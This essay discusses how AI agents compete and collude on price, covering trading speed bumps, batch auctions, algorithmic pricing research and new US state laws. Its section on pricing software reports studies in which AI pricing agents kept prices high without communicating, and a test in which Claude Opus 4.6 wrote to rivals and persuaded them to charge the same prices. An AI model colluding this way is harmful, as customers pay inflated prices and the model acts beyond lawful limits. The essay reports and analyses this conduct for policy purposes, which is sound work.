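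Some exchanges have tried a *speed bump*, a short deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This works because IEX can update the prices of certain orders in the meantime. It doesn't change who arrives first, since everyone is delayed equally. Other exchanges delay only the orders that accept an offer, so the trader who made it has time to cancel. Critics object that traders can then display attractive offers and withdraw them as soon as somebody tries to accept.

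Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough solution in 2015, the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then carries them out together at a single price. If the interval is a tenth of a second, a trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only when news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second, which happens about one time in 10,000. Traders whose orders fall in the same batch have to compete on price.

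A batch auction limits the advantage of speed in trading, roughly as the action cap did in StarCraft. An AI that is only a few millionths of a second faster gains almost nothing, but one that predicts a company's profits better than anyone else still makes money and helps make share prices more accurate. The main difficulty is that if only one exchange adopts batch auctions, it may lose business to the others.

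### Why a shop may match its rival's price

Two bicycle shops face each other across a street. One raises its price for a helmet to €50, the other follows, and both prices stay there. European and American law prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, but the owners normally haven't broken the law if each merely read the other's price tag, because that isn't an agreement. A court can order owners to stop agreeing on prices, but it can't sensibly order them to ignore the other shop when they set their own.

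People also tolerate matching because it often lowers prices, as when a shop follows a rival's cut to keep its customers. But this benefit depends on a fairly slow response. In an invented example, two shops buy helmets for €30 each, and 100 people a week buy one from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge €50, each sells 50 helmets and makes €1,000 a week. If one cuts its price to €49, it sells all 100 and makes €1,900 a week until the other follows, after which each makes €950.

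If the rival takes a week to respond, the first shop gains €900 in that week and then earns €50 a week less than before. Those losses would take 18 weeks to cancel the gain, so the cut may well be worthwhile. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the shop gains almost nothing and starts losing €50 a week at once. Neither shop then has a reason to cut its price, and customers go on paying €50. The permission to match prices therefore depends partly on people being slow to respond, which the law doesn't mention.

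### What pricing software does

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs can learn to keep prices well above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate. The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running score of how profitable each one is. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

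These programs were not very practical. They often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models can start work with just a page of instructions. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market, and it soon charged more than the competitive price. How much more depended on seemingly harmless wording in its instructions.

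Newer models behave similarly. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets with two and three firms. They found that even a model whose written reasoning accurately described how it set prices could keep them above the competitive level. An owner therefore can't rely on an AI's written reasoning to find out whether customers are paying too much.

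Models have also found ways to avoid competing without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that sold several products divided the market among themselves without communicating. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 went further in a simulated vending-machine business. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it wrote to its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices. A human owner who did that would be fixing prices, so forbidding an AI to do it requires no new principle.

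It is less certain how often separate AIs would keep prices high in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that experiments typically use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and data. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how those stations set prices, but the pattern is what one would expect if the programs had stopped competing hard.

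### New laws on pricing algorithms

American states have started to regulate such software, mostly where competitors share it. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. Since January 2026 California has prohibited firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Neither law clearly covers the bicycle shops if each has its own AI and both AIs read only public prices, which is the situation Calvano and colleagues studied.

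Other new laws concern prices that a single firm tailors to each customer. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York City's council voted to stop companies from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* says a similar state bill for certain products and services would make New York the third state with such a ban. These laws protect a customer whose data suggest she will pay more, but two shops that both charge everyone €50 would comply with them.

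US states are adding rules on algorithmic pricing. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reported in October that Maryland had a ban in force and 24 states were considering further measures. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026) describes an increasingly complex patchwork of state rules. Terziev and Gulker argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026) that vague and inconsistent laws leave firms unsure what they may do. They have a point, since a badly drafted ban could cover a shop that uses a spreadsheet to add 20 per cent to its costs. But existing law depends on finding an agreement, so it does little when two programs keep prices high without one.

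### Whether customers gain from a stronger competitor

The best defence of letting an AI compete as hard as it can is that customers benefit. Suppose two shops buy helmets for €30 and sell them for €35. One shop's AI finds a supplier that charges €25, and the shop lowers its price to €31. A hundred customers a week save €4 each, or €400 in total. The other shop loses its profit of €250 a week, but it had no right to those customers. A rule that made the AI compete less hard would protect the other shop's owner at the customers' expense.

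This argument is much stronger here than when an agent bargains over a single sale, where whatever the seller gains by bluffing comes from the buyer. It is a good reason to reject any general duty of restraint towards weaker competitors. But it holds only if customers receive the savings, and they don't when two AIs keep the price at €50.

The savings may also disappear after the weaker shop closes. If the survivor then charged €45, customers would pay €1,000 a week more than they did before the AI arrived. A price that high would normally attract a new competitor, but anyone thinking of opening a shop would know that the AI could cut its prices the morning they opened and raise them again once they had gone. Customers are therefore most likely to keep their savings where new firms can enter easily and survive long enough to become known.

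### A verdict for each permission

| Permission | Verdict for an AI | Extra limit for a dominant firm |
|---|---|---|
| Outpacing | Keep where speed improves the service; give it up where speed only decides who gets a fixed prize | Do not slow down rivals that depend on its systems |
| Undercutting | Keep | Do not price below its own costs to drive rivals out |
| Copying | Keep for public prices and common ideas; allow a new design a head start | Do not use private data from rivals that sell through it |
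| Matching prices | Keep, but only at a slow, fixed pace | Do not punish a rival's price cut |

An AI may use its speed to beat rivals if customers would benefit from every competitor being that fast. They would benefit if every bicycle shop answered questions at midnight and finished repairs the same day. They would not benefit from faster latency arbitrage (trading on a price change before others can react) or faster bots that buy concert tickets ahead of fans, because the extra speed creates no more shares or seats. In those cases the exchange or ticket seller should remove the advantage of being faster, since a trader or fan who slows down alone loses out to those who don't.

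Undercutting needs the fewest changes, because low prices are the main benefit of competition to customers. But an AI makes selling at a loss more dangerous, because it can work out how long a particular rival can survive. European courts presume that a dominant firm abuses its position if it prices below its average variable cost, roughly what it spends on producing each extra item. Any operator could set that figure as its AI's minimum price, with exceptions for clearance sales and short introductory offers.

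Copying is useful because it spreads good ideas, but it used to take time. If a shop spends €20,000 designing a bicycle trailer and makes €1,000 a week while nobody else sells one, it recovers the money in 20 weeks. A human rival might need 40 weeks to copy the trailer. If an AI needs two, the shop makes only €2,000 first and probably won't design another product. In 1918 the US Supreme Court faced a similar problem when a news agency took fresh stories from the Associated Press and telegraphed them to its own papers. The justices protected the stories only while they still had commercial value as news. Later courts have applied that decision narrowly, but giving designers a short head start would suit products that an AI can copy in days.

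Matching prices is the hardest permission to settle, because customers lose even though each shop's action is harmless by itself. Two competing shops should not share an AI that sees both sides' private data, and their AIs should not send each other messages about price. Those rules don't hurt customers, but they don't bring back the week in which a shop could profit from a price cut before its rival matched it. A regulator or an online marketplace could do that by letting each shop change a price only once a week. The limit has to bind both shops, because a shop that adopted it alone would risk being undercut every day by a faster rival. It would suit bicycle helmets better than strawberries, which may spoil within the week. Customers would sometimes wait several days for the second shop to match a cut, but they could buy from the first shop in the meantime.
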